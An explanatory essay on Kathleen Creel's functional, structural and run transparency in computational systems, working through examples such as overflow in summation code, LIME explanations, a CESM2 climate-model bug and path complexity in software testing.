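# Functional, structural and run transparency: three ways of knowing how a computational system works

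## What it means to know how a program works

A computer program is a set of instructions that a machine can carry out. A user may know what it returns for a given input, a programmer may know how its lines fit together, and an engineer may know what went wrong during a particular run on a particular machine. Philosophers of science call such knowledge *transparency* and the lack of it *opacity*. Their interest grew out of computer simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) traces simulation from its beginnings in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War to its spread into most of the sciences. Scientists now depend on results that nobody could work out by hand. When a result is surprising, they need to find out whether it reflects the climate or galaxy under study or is an artefact, an unwanted product of the computation.

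In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program: knowing which algorithm it carries out, how its code realises that algorithm, and what happened when it ran on a particular occasion.

### Adding the numbers from 1 to n

A program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n in more than one way. For n = 4, the answer is 10. The obvious method is what programmers call a loop, which starts from zero and adds each number in turn, from 1 to n. A shorter method uses the formula n(n+1)/2. The formula works because if you write the numbers 1 to n in a row and the same numbers backwards underneath, each of the n columns adds up to n+1. The two rows together come to n(n+1), and one row is half of that.

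Each method is an *algorithm*, a finite sequence of exactly defined steps for computing something. The two algorithms are different, since for n = 1,000,000 the loop needs a million additions, while the formula needs one addition, one multiplication and one division. Yet they share an *input-output function*, which in the mathematical sense is a pairing of each input with one output. A list of inputs and outputs, however long, would therefore not show which algorithm had produced it, though the running time might give a hint.

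To run on a machine, an algorithm needs *code*, the text of a program in some programming language. In the language C the two methods could look like this:

```c
uint32_t sum_loop(uint32_t n) {
    uint32_t total = 0;
    for (uint32_t k = 1; k <= n; k++) total = total + k;
    return total;
}

uint32_t sum_formula(uint32_t n) {
    return n * (n + 1) / 2;
}
```

The label `uint32_t` means that the machine stores each number in 32 binary digits, or bits, without a sign. The largest number that fits is 4,294,967,295, after which the count starts again from zero, like the odometer of an old car.

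The two pieces of code return the same result for every n up to 65,535 but differ at n = 65,536. There the product n(n+1) is 4,295,032,832, which is too big for 32 bits. The machine keeps only the excess over 4,294,967,296, which is 65,536, halves it, and returns 32,768. The loop returns the correct answer, 2,147,516,416, because it never has to store anything larger than the sum itself. It stays correct until n = 92,682, where the sum also exceeds 32 bits.

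The formula is correct, but the code produces an error at 65,536 because it multiplies before it halves. The error would disappear if the code first halved whichever of n and n+1 is even, or if the program were written in Python, where whole numbers can grow to any size. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the language, the compiler (the software that translates code into machine instructions) and the computer can each change what a simulation returns.

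Finally there is the *run*, one execution of the code on one machine with one input. Let n be 100. Both pieces of code should return 5,050, which the machine stores in binary as 1001110111010. Suppose a cosmic ray strikes the memory chip and turns the leading 1 into a 0. That digit stood for 4,096, so the machine returns 954. If the program is the loop, the strike has this effect at any point after the 91st addition. Before then, the running total is below 4,096 and the bit is still 0, so a flip would add 4,096 and the program would return 9,146. Neither the algorithm nor the code contains this error, and a second run would almost certainly give 5,050.

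### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel defines *functional transparency* as "knowledge of the algorithmic functioning of the whole". In the example, this means knowing whether the program uses the loop or the formula. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. It requires understanding how the code, as written, brings about the result, not just being able to read the lines. Someone who sees that the formula program multiplies before it halves, and that the product must fit in 32 bits, has this knowledge and can predict the failure at 65,536. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran in a particular instance, including the hardware and the input data. A person needs this knowledge to explain the 954.

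Creel bases the definitions on the computer scientist Donald Knuth's distinction between an algorithm, which is an abstract mathematical object, and a program, which is a particular instantiation of it. Many programs can instantiate the same algorithm, in different languages and with differently arranged parts, so someone can know the algorithm without knowing what the parts of a given program are.

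A system is functionally transparent, in Creel's sense, when it is possible to know the high-level logical rules by which it turns an input into an output. She describes this as knowing which algorithm the program instantiates, and at one point she lists the three kinds with "algorithmic transparency" in place of "functional transparency". This is more demanding than knowing which outputs go with which inputs. The word "functional" can suggest the weaker meaning because a mathematical function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. A person with a complete table of sums from 1 to 65,535 has input-output knowledge over that range but no functional transparency, because the table fits the loop and the formula equally well. Creel also excludes from functional transparency the analysis of a system through the relations among its parts, which belongs to structural transparency.

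Knowing a program's inputs and outputs is enough for someone who only wants the sum. But Creel notes that, on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, observable inputs and outputs alone are not enough to explain anything, because an explanation has to identify parts and the causal relations among them.

### Marr's three levels

A well-known ancestor of Creel's scheme appears in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of David Marr's *Vision* (1982). Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

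The most abstract level, which Marr called *computational theory*, concerns what the device does and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition. The next level, *representation and algorithm*, concerns how the device does it. The register might hold prices as decimal numerals and add them digit by digit from the right, carrying where necessary. The third level, *hardware implementation*, concerns how the procedure is physically carried out. The register uses wires and transistors, but a child may follow the same carrying procedure with a pencil.

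In a note, Creel says that functional transparency resembles Marr's level of representation and algorithm, and that run transparency resembles his level of hardware implementation. The second resemblance is looser, because Marr's hardware level describes a type of device, whereas run transparency concerns a single run, with its particular data and accidents. Structural transparency has no obvious place among Marr's levels, since he did not treat the text of a program separately from the algorithm and the machine.

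Marr's computational theory has no counterpart in Creel's scheme. Input-output knowledge covers only half of it, the "what" but not the "why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators have attended to the "what" and neglected the "why". On their reading, the "why" requires looking outside the device, at the environment in which it has to work. Suppose a sports league uses the sum from 1 to n to count the matches in a tournament where each of n+1 teams plays every other team once. The second team to enter adds one match, the next adds two, and the last adds n. This fact about tournaments explains why the league's computer should add up those numbers, and a person could know the algorithm, the code and every detail of a run without knowing it.

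| Question | Creel's kind | Marr's level | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the program compute, and why? | none | computational theory | the sum from 1 to n, because the league needs a count of matches |
| Which algorithm does it carry out? | functional | representation and algorithm | repeated addition, or n(n+1)/2 |
| How does the code realise the algorithm? | structural | none | multiplication before halving, in 32 bits |
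| What happened on this occasion? | run | hardware implementation, in part | n = 100, one flipped bit, output 954 |

### Opaque to whom?

Creel was responding to a discussion that the philosopher Paul Humphreys had begun. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, he called the relation between the initial and final states of many simulations epistemically opaque, since people cannot directly inspect or check most of the steps in between. The standard definition comes from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

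Under this definition, a process is opaque even to an agent who knows all but one of its relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the agent could not come to know all of them, even if the agent could come to know any particular one. A person can check any one addition in a run of the loop, but nobody could check every addition in a run of a climate model. Humphreys accordingly says that no human can examine and justify every element of the processes behind a simulation's output.

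Humphreys describes the two notions as a weaker and a stronger sense of opacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, objects that essential opacity is a different kind of thing, because it comes from the agent's nature and so affects every agent of that nature, whatever their circumstances. Both descriptions seem right. Essential opacity is stronger because it entails ordinary opacity, and it also has a different source.

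A more serious complaint concerns the "relevant elements". Claus Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, asks how finely to divide the process. One could count the whole loop as a single computation, or count each of the 65,536 additions, or count each operation on a single bit. If the elements are large, there are few enough for a scientist to know something about each, so the opacity seems to vanish. If they are tiny, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Creel's division offers another way to make the definition more precise, by separating three things the relevant elements might be: the rules of the algorithm, the workings of the code, and the events of a run.

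Both of Humphreys's definitions mention an agent, and Hajo Greif argues in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that opacity therefore depends on who the agent is. Individuals differ in what they know and in what they want from a process, so they differ in which elements they can recognise and which they consider relevant. Kinds of agent also differ in how much information they can handle and how complex it can be. Greif concludes that a process is "essentially" opaque to the extent that the agent has no realistic means of getting past certain real-world limits, so this opacity is neither a fixed property of the process nor a logical impossibility.

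Gaspard de Prony's work during the French Revolution shows the first sort of difference. He organised a large staff of human calculators to produce mathematical tables for the new decimal system. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* observes that each calculator needed to understand only their own step, while the mathematician in charge could, at least in principle, check the whole. The process was therefore opaque to the calculators but transparent to its designer. Beisbart suggests that when philosophers call a simulation opaque without saying to whom, they can be taken to mean opaque to a human being or scientist of average ability.

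*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), by Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and governments may keep a system secret. People may lack the training to read code. And machine learning may work in a way that does not match human reasoning, so that even a trained reader with full access cannot understand it. The first two sources have nothing to do with computation as such, and could be remedied by a court order and a programming course respectively. Creel sets them aside and deals only with the opacity that "vexes skilled and knowledgeable creators and users" of these systems.

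### Three senses of "in principle"

Arguments about opacity often depend on whether someone could remove it "in principle". Humphreys distrusts the phrase, and calls it a "philosophical fantasy" to claim, as the philosopher Manfred Stöckler had, that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without computers. The phrase can mean at least three things, and the formula program shows how they differ. Suppose we want to know which inputs make the code give a wrong sum.

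The weakest meaning is that there is a fact to be known. There is one here, because the code accepts 4,294,967,296 different inputs and its output for each is either right or wrong.

A stronger meaning is that a *feasible computation* could find the fact. In this case, an ordinary computer can test all those inputs in less than a minute. A 64-bit version of the same program would have about 1.8 × 10^19 inputs. The fact would still exist, but testing every input at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Feasibility also depends on the method, since a little algebra settles the 64-bit case with no testing.

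The strongest meaning is that a human could grasp the fact after a computation had found it. Listed in full, the answer for the 32-bit program has 4,294,901,760 entries, too many for anyone to take in. But the list can be replaced by a short statement that the code fails for every n from 65,536 upwards, because from there on the product no longer fits. Not every computed answer has such a summary. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice for any map, with the help of a computer that checked more than 1,000 configurations. The computation was feasible, but Beisbart reports the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's argument that no human could go through that part of the proof by hand in a reasonable time.

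In Humphreys's sense, a process is essentially opaque to agents whose nature makes it impossible for them to know all its elements. This leaves open whether there is a fact to know and whether another agent or a machine could find it.

### Neural networks and their weights

A neural network differs from all the programs discussed so far, which people wrote with an algorithm in mind. It is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the *weight* of that input, adds up the products, and applies a fixed rule to the total. In the original perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, the rule was to return 1 if the total exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Take a perceptron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a threshold of 1. If both weights are 0.6, it returns 1 only when both inputs are 1,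 which is the logical operation AND. If both weights are 1.2, the same code computes OR, because a single input of 1 is enough to exceed the threshold.

Modern networks have far too many weights for anyone to choose by hand, so engineers *train* them. They usually start with random weights and write a *learning algorithm*, which runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions the weights stay fixed, and the network turns new inputs into outputs by the procedure those weights determine, called the *learned algorithm*. Creel stresses that a machine learning system contains both algorithms, and that researchers have sought transparency about each. In later work Humphreys, too, turned from simulations to networks. Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and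 the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys called their opacity "representational", partly because a network builds its own internal representations of the data and spreads them over many units.

An engineer could train a network to add the numbers from 1 to n by giving it pairs such as 3 and 6, or 4 and 10, until its answers were right for every n up to 100. She would have all the code, which would consist of the same multiplications and additions as the code of any other network of that shape. She could print out every weight, though it is an open question whether the weights count as code or data. She would know the learning algorithm completely, because she wrote it. But she would not know from any of this whether the trained network adds the numbers one by one, uses something like n(n+1)/2, or follows some procedure that nobody has written down.

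## Functional transparency: knowing which algorithm a program carries out

Anyone who can run a program can find out what it returns for a particular input, but usually not what it returns for every input. Consider a small image classifier that takes a picture of a handwritten digit and returns a label from 0 to 9. If the pictures are 28 by 28 pixels and each pixel has one of 256 shades of grey, there are 256^784 possible pictures, or about 10^1888, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Even with 8 by 8 pixels, each either black or white, there are 2^64 possible pictures, and trying them all would take centuries.

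Developers test a classifier on a sample, perhaps 10,000 pictures kept out of the training data. A classifier can score well on this sample and still behave very differently on other inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, mention a data set in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the answer to be predicted, in both the training and validation data. A program that relied on the ID number could do well on the validation data and be useless for new patients.

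Some people need to know only a program's inputs and outputs. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) describes a program that estimates the risk of lending to a bank's customers. A teller has to know what to type in, including the right format for a date of birth, and which number to pass on. An engineer who wants to change the program's behaviour has to know about the variables between the input and the output.

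Even a complete table of inputs and outputs would not show which algorithm a program carries out, as with the sums from 1 to n. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, illustrates this with the problem of connecting a set of points using the shortest total length. If the points are 20 towns, the aim is to connect them all with as little road as possible. One algorithm sorts the 190 possible roads by length and goes down the list, building each road unless its two ends are already connected. Another lists all 20^18 loop-free networks that connect the towns and picks the shortest. If no two roads have the same length, both algorithms always return the same network. But the first takes a fraction of a second, while the second, at a billion networks per second, takes about eight million years.

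Someone who knows the algorithm can also draw conclusions about inputs nobody has tried. For example, a mathematician can prove that the road-by-road method finds the shortest network for every possible map of towns.

### One algorithm, many programs

Many programs can carry out the same algorithm, which philosophers call *multiple realisation*. Every mergesort program, for example, sorts a list by splitting it in two, sorting each half by the same method, and merging the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort is a different algorithm for the same task. It picks one item as a "pivot", puts smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and then sorts each part the same way.

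Creel's definition of functional transparency assumes that there is a fact about which algorithm a program carries out. In *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017), Yanofsky defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially the same", but concedes that it is partly subjective which programs these are.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) go further in *When are two algorithms the same?* and argue that no precise definition could capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. The usual modern version replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger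 until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions here. For 1,000,000 and 1, it takes 999,999 subtractions, whereas the modern version needs one division. Mathematicians nevertheless call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

Blass and colleagues think the right answer depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. A person who has to run it cares about how long it takes. A mathematician who wants to extend it from whole numbers to polynomials cares about the idea behind it, which is that division always leaves a remainder smaller than the divisor.

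They also describe a difficulty that remains even for one person with one purpose. Some versions of quicksort choose the pivot by taking the median of three items from the list. Using five items instead of three hardly seems to make it a new algorithm, and neither does using seven instead of five. But if the number grows to include the whole list, finding the median is practically as hard as sorting, and few people would still call the result quicksort. All the small changes together therefore fail to preserve the algorithm, even though they should if each one preserves it.

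Doubrovinski responds to such problems by measuring how far apart two programs are, instead of asking whether they are the same. The measure applies to programs that compute the same function. One program is turned into the other by a chain of rewriting procedures, each of which would leave the function of *any* program unchanged. Each chain is scored by the length of the shortest description of its most complicated procedure, and the distance between the programs is the lowest score of any chain. Adding a comment to the code requires only a simple procedure, while replacing exhaustive search with a clever method may require one that contains a great deal of specific information. The measure gives "more or less the same algorithm" a precise meaning, but it is not a practical test, because Doubrovinski proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no computer program can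 even estimate these distances reliably.

We can say definitely which algorithm a program carries out only after deciding how detailed the description should be. This hardly matters in clear cases, since exhaustive search and the road-by-road method are different algorithms by any sensible standard. It matters more when someone claims to know *part* of an algorithm, or says that a small repair has changed it.

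### Programs that nobody wrote

Creel gives two examples of how a program's makers can fail to know its algorithm. One is *genetic programming*, a technique that loosely imitates natural selection. A computer assembles programs from a large pool of program fragments and runs them on a task. It keeps the programs that do best, randomly swaps pieces between them, randomly changes the pieces, and repeats the process for many rounds. The programmer writes the evolutionary procedure and sets the task, but does not write the resulting program.

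A small example shows why the result can be hard to understand. The task is to return 2, 6 and 12 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The program x·x + 1 returns 2, 5 and 10, and the program x + x returns 2, 4 and 6. If the computer swaps the 1 at the end of the first program with the x at the end of the second, it gets x·x + x, which scores perfectly. But (x+1)·(x+1) − (x+1) also scores perfectly, because it is a more roundabout form of the same function. So does x·x + x + (x−1)·(x−2)·(x−3), a different function that returns 26 instead of 20 for the input 4. If the score depends only on the outputs, nothing in the process favours the program that a person would find easiest to understand.

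Anyone who knows some algebra can simplify these formulas, but real evolved programs are often long and unintuitive. Creel notes that people may know what class of algorithm such a program belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself, as if they knew only that the program in the miniature case computes some polynomial. She says only that such programs may fail to be functionally transparent, which seems right. No programmer can explain what evolved code was meant to do, but people can sometimes work out the rules from the code.

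### Kludges in climate models

Creel's other example concerns programs that people did write. A climate model calculates the movement of air and water over a grid covering the Earth. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid to capture, so modellers represent them with separate sub-models. Over the years they add more sub-models, and when the parts do not work well together they patch the code. Programmers call a patch that works but has no principled justification a *kludge*. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's description of a kludge as "an inelegant, 'botched together' piece of program".

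The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg brought kludges into the debate about opacity. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), they argue that understanding a complex climate model by analysing its parts is extremely difficult or even impossible. Modellers choose a kludge because it improves the whole model at the time, and later parts of the model may come to depend on it. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022), Lenhard adds that kludging is to some extent inevitable in building complex simulations. Creel argues that a model may appear to have a tidy high-level algorithm when its kludges have changed which algorithm it carries out.

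Something like this happened in CESM2, an American climate model, although the scientists who investigated it do not call it a kludge. The model's cloud code capped the number of ice particles. The cap dated from an earlier version and had stopped an old formula from producing too many. Developers replaced the formula with a more realistic one, which relates ice formation to temperature and airborne particles, but did not update the cap to allow for the new sources of ice. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022), in *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*, found that the model made the last ice age much too cold. After 100 simulated years, the world was 9.0 °C colder than before industrialisation, whereas geological evidence suggests a difference of 4.4 to 6.8 °C. Without the cap, the difference fell to about 6.9 °C.

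A scientist who cited the new formula to explain how the model treated ice would have misdescribed the model, even if they stated the formula correctly. Removing the cap made little difference to the simulated pre-industrial climate but a large difference to the simulated ice age. Whether the cap changed the algorithm therefore plausibly depends on what the model is for, as Blass and colleagues would expect. After the cap was removed, in some regions the model also produced about ten times as many ice particles as scientists observe, until the team shortened the time step of the cloud calculations.

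This case also counts against the strongest version of Lenhard and Winsberg's claim, since the scientists did trace much of the error to particular pieces of code. O'Loughlin makes the same objection with another example. Scientists ran a model nearly 300 times to find out why it was too warm when given new emissions data, and they identified the cloud components as the main cause. Kludges make it harder to know a program's algorithm, but people can sometimes find them and revise their description of the program.

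### How LIME explains a single prediction

When people cannot read a program's rules from its code, they may try to infer them from its behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a well-known technique for this called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It is "local" because it explains one prediction at a time. It is also "model-agnostic", meaning that it works on any classifier, because it treats the classifier as a black box.

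Suppose a classifier has diagnosed a patient with flu. LIME proceeds as follows:

1. It describes the patient by a list of features that a person can understand, such as "sneeze" and "headache", each marked 1 for present.
2. It makes many altered versions of the patient by randomly changing some of the 1s to 0s.
3. It runs the classifier on each version and records the probability of flu that it returns.
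4. It gives each version a weight, which is larger the closer that version is to the real patient.
5. It fits a *sparse linear model* to the results. This is a formula that multiplies each of a few features by a number and adds up the products.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises the following sum:

```
L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where  L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²
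and    π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)
```

Here f is the classifier, x is the real patient, z is an altered version, and z′ is the list of 1s and 0s that describes z. L adds up the squared differences between the classifier's outputs and those of the simple model. π(z) makes nearby versions count for more, with D measuring the distance from the real patient and σ setting how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any formula with more than K features, which rules such formulas out. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so they first select K features with a standard statistical method called Lasso and then fit the formula's coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 altered versions, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees.

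In the LIME paper's flu example, LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as supporting the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. Creel writes the explanation as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue => flu", which wrongly suggests that all three counted in favour. A doctor can compare LIME's list with what she knows about flu and decide whether to trust the diagnosis.

LIME can reveal problems that don't show up in a test score. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages from internet discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It correctly classified 94% of messages outside its training data. But LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern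 peculiar to the data set and would probably have failed on messages from elsewhere.

### Does LIME reveal part of the algorithm?

Creel classifies LIME as providing partial functional transparency because it reveals the parts of the algorithm that the system used to make a particular decision, but not the whole algorithm. She adds that this is more useful to a doctor than a step-by-step account of the classifier, which might weigh thousands of tiny factors that mean nothing to the doctor.

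Yet Creel also admits that the original system never builds a sparse linear model when making decisions, and she describes LIME as wrapping an "ersatz explanation" around the program's true functioning. This is hard to reconcile with her classification. If functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the program carries out, it does not require knowing a formula that the program does not use.

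LIME's explanation can fail to show which rule a program follows. Suppose one program diagnoses flu only if a patient has both a sneeze and a headache, and another diagnoses it if the patient has either. For a patient with both symptoms, suppose LIME tests each of the four combinations once, with σ = 1 and straight-line distance. The real patient gets a weight of 1, each version with one symptom gets 0.37, and the version with neither gets 0.14. The best linear formula without a constant term then multiplies each symptom by 0.42 for the "both" program and by 0.58 for the "either" program. In each case the doctor sees the same two symptoms, equally important, although the programs give different diagnoses for every patient who has only one of them.

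Further queries would tell these two programs apart because their input-output functions differ, but no amount of querying would distinguish two programs that share an input-output function. LIME uses only a classifier's output f(z), so if it tries the same altered inputs on both of those programs, it must produce the same explanation for both. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the technique and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) accordingly say that LIME analyses the relationship between inputs and outputs rather than the model's internal workings.

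LIME's explanations also depend on choices unrelated to the classifier. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), they can be sensitive to how the user samples the altered versions, how the weights decrease with distance, and what kind of simple model the user fits. Knab and colleagues report that even repeated runs on the same prediction can give noticeably different explanations, although the classifier's algorithm stays the same.

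LIME's output seems more accurately described as a summary of input-output knowledge near one case than as a description of the algorithm. One could defend Creel by appealing to the earlier point that people can describe an algorithm in more or less detail. Perhaps "it weighs up sneezing and headache" is a correct but very coarse description of what the classifier does. This will sometimes be true, and if the classifier is itself a sparse linear model, LIME may come close to recovering its actual rule. But the user could not tell from LIME's output that it had done so, which is why "summary" seems the better term. Such a summary is far more useful than a raw table and can rule out some algorithms, such as any that ignore the word "Posting", but it does not identify which of the remaining algorithms the classifier carries out.

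An argument about scientific models supports this conclusion, though it addresses a different question. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who train a model on a natural phenomenon, explain the model with a tool like LIME, and take the explanation to show how the phenomenon works. The scientists may check that the model is *reliable*, meaning that its predictions match what happens. They may also check that the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes the model. Neither check establishes that the model works the same way the phenomenon does.

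The argument holds even if the model is perfectly accurate. Oh and Jin imagine two models that both predict the phenomenon perfectly for every input, but only one does so through a structure like the phenomenon's own. A scientist could have a perfectly faithful explanation of either model. If she had the one with the right structure, her beliefs about the phenomenon would be true, but only by luck, because she would have had exactly the same evidence for false beliefs with the other model.

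The argument leaves the structure of the phenomenon undetermined, but Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation can tell us about the model. To apply their reasoning to LIME, we have to treat the classifier as the phenomenon and LIME's linear formula as the model. The formula is easy to understand completely, so faithfulness to it is not an issue. But even if the formula matched the classifier on every input, this would not show that the classifier works by adding up weighted symptoms. In practice, LIME aims only to match the classifier approximately, for cases similar to one patient's.

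Scientists often cannot look inside a phenomenon, but the owner of a classifier can inspect its code and weights and intervene on them. So the argument shows only that matching outputs are not enough to identify an algorithm, and other evidence might be.

Oh and Jin also discuss building known facts about a phenomenon into a model, so that its main parts and their connections have to be right. The model can still carry out each step in its own way. Similarly, someone may know for certain that a program finds common divisors by taking remainders, but not whether its code obtains each remainder by division or by repeated subtraction.

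## Structural transparency: knowing how the code produces the result

A programmer can read the code to find out whether a program obtains its remainders by division or by repeated subtraction. But someone can understand every line of a program and still not know what the lines do together. The loop program that adds the numbers from 1 to n has only three working lines, and a beginner could explain each of them, yet experienced readers could easily miss its fault. The loop continues as long as the counter k is no greater than n. If n is 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits in 32 bits, k goes back to 0 after reaching n instead of exceeding it, and the program, as written, runs forever.

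Someone with structural transparency could predict this failure, because she would see how the counter, the comparison and the 32-bit limit interact. It is harder to say in general what such a person must know or be able to do.

### Following the steps

In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys proposed that a process is transparent if people can decompose it into steps that are all methodologically sound, both on their own and "in combination with others". Humphreys also suggested there that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a human to examine each step. Humphreys later wrote that simulations are hard to examine this way because their computations are "so fast and so complex" that no group of humans can reproduce or understand them.

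Creel replies that speed is not the obstacle. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a person can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Slowing down a long computation would not help, because there are too many operations to check. A program that performs a billion operations a second performs 3.6 trillion in an hour, and a person checking one per second without sleeping would need about 114,000 years to check them all.

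Decomposition is also too easy. Most programs already consist of named blocks that each do one thing, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A newcomer to a climate model can list these blocks and learn what each one returns. Creel points out that the newcomer may still not know how the blocks interact to produce the result or how much each contributes.

This criticism is a little unfair to Humphreys, whose definition also requires the steps to be acceptable in combination. In the formula program, adding 1, multiplying and halving are each acceptable on their own, but together they give a wrong answer at n = 65,536, so the program fails his test. But everything that was hard to know then falls under "in combination", and we cannot learn it by examining the steps one at a time.

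### Lipton's two criteria

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) calls a machine learning model *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human ability keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. On this criterion, a model's size can matter more than its type, so a linear formula with 10,000 terms may be less transparent than a small neural network.

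A decision tree shows an ambiguity in the criterion. The tree is a chart of yes/no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. If every route through the tree has 20 questions, a person can work out the prediction for one patient in a few minutes, but the whole tree contains 1,048,575 questions. Because of this gap, Lipton suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one that depends on the size of the whole model and one that depends on the work needed for a single prediction.

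Creel objects to judging a model's transparency by a single prediction. A program might have one trivial path that immediately prints an error message and thousands of others that nobody could follow. If one traceable path were enough, a program's transparency would depend only on its simplest path. She allows that Lipton may have meant every path, and his remark about size suggests that he at least saw the problem. Researchers can avoid it by keeping models small. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to make them simulatable. A tree with at most four questions on any path has at most 15 questions in total, so a person can survey all of it.

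Lipton's other criterion is *decomposability*, which requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. For example, one question in a decision tree might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. He warns that such explanations can be fragile. A model might associate flu vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on what other information it includes.

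Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 20% of unvaccinated old people and 10% of vaccinated old people catch flu, while the rates for young people are 4% and 2%. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups. Suppose also that the groups are equally large, and that 90% of the old and 10% of the young are vaccinated. Then 9.2% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 5.6% of unvaccinated people. A linear model that includes age will give vaccination a negative weight, while one without age will give it a positive weight. So a person cannot interpret the weight, however intuitive it seems, without knowing which other features the model includes.

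Simulatability and decomposability are independent criteria. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable, but this does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A person can work through a formula with three inputs labelled only A, B and C without being able to explain what A's weight represents. A formula with 10,000 clearly labelled terms might be decomposable but far too long to work through.

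Creel thinks structural transparency captures the best features of both criteria. Engineers sometimes draw an architecture diagram to show how a program's parts are related, and a person who knows these relations can often predict what the program will do on a path she has never traced.

### Counting the paths

Checking a program by tracing every path through it can take too long to be practical. Each branch, where the program does one of two things depending on a condition, can double the number of paths. With 50 independent branches, there are 2^50 paths, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing a million per second would take about 36 years. Ten more branches would increase this to about 36,500 years.

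Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, call the number of possible paths through a program its *path complexity*. They estimate that real software has about one two-way branch for every ten lines of code. A program of 1,000 lines would therefore have about 10^30 paths, and scientific programs of 100,000 lines are common. At one test per second, they estimate that the longest typical program that could be tested exhaustively in five to ten years is about 300 lines. This calculation treats 2^30 as 10^8, but it is about 10^9, so the limit should be nearer 280 lines. The tenfold error makes little difference to the conclusion because the number of paths grows exponentially with program length.

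Automating the tests makes little difference either. In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) imagine that each test takes only as long as light needs to travel one metre. Testing a 1,000-line program would still take about 10,000 lifetimes of the universe. Many computers could share the work, but they would have to report their results to one place, which also takes time. Some programs, such as large climate simulators, cannot be divided into short separate tests because each step depends on everything the program has done before.

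Testers therefore have to choose which paths to try. NIST (1996), the American standards institute, describes a method that relies on the much smaller number of *independent* paths, which is 51 for 50 two-way branches in a row. A set of 51 tests can exercise every branch in both directions, but it may miss a fault that appears only when, say, the third and seventeenth conditions are both true.

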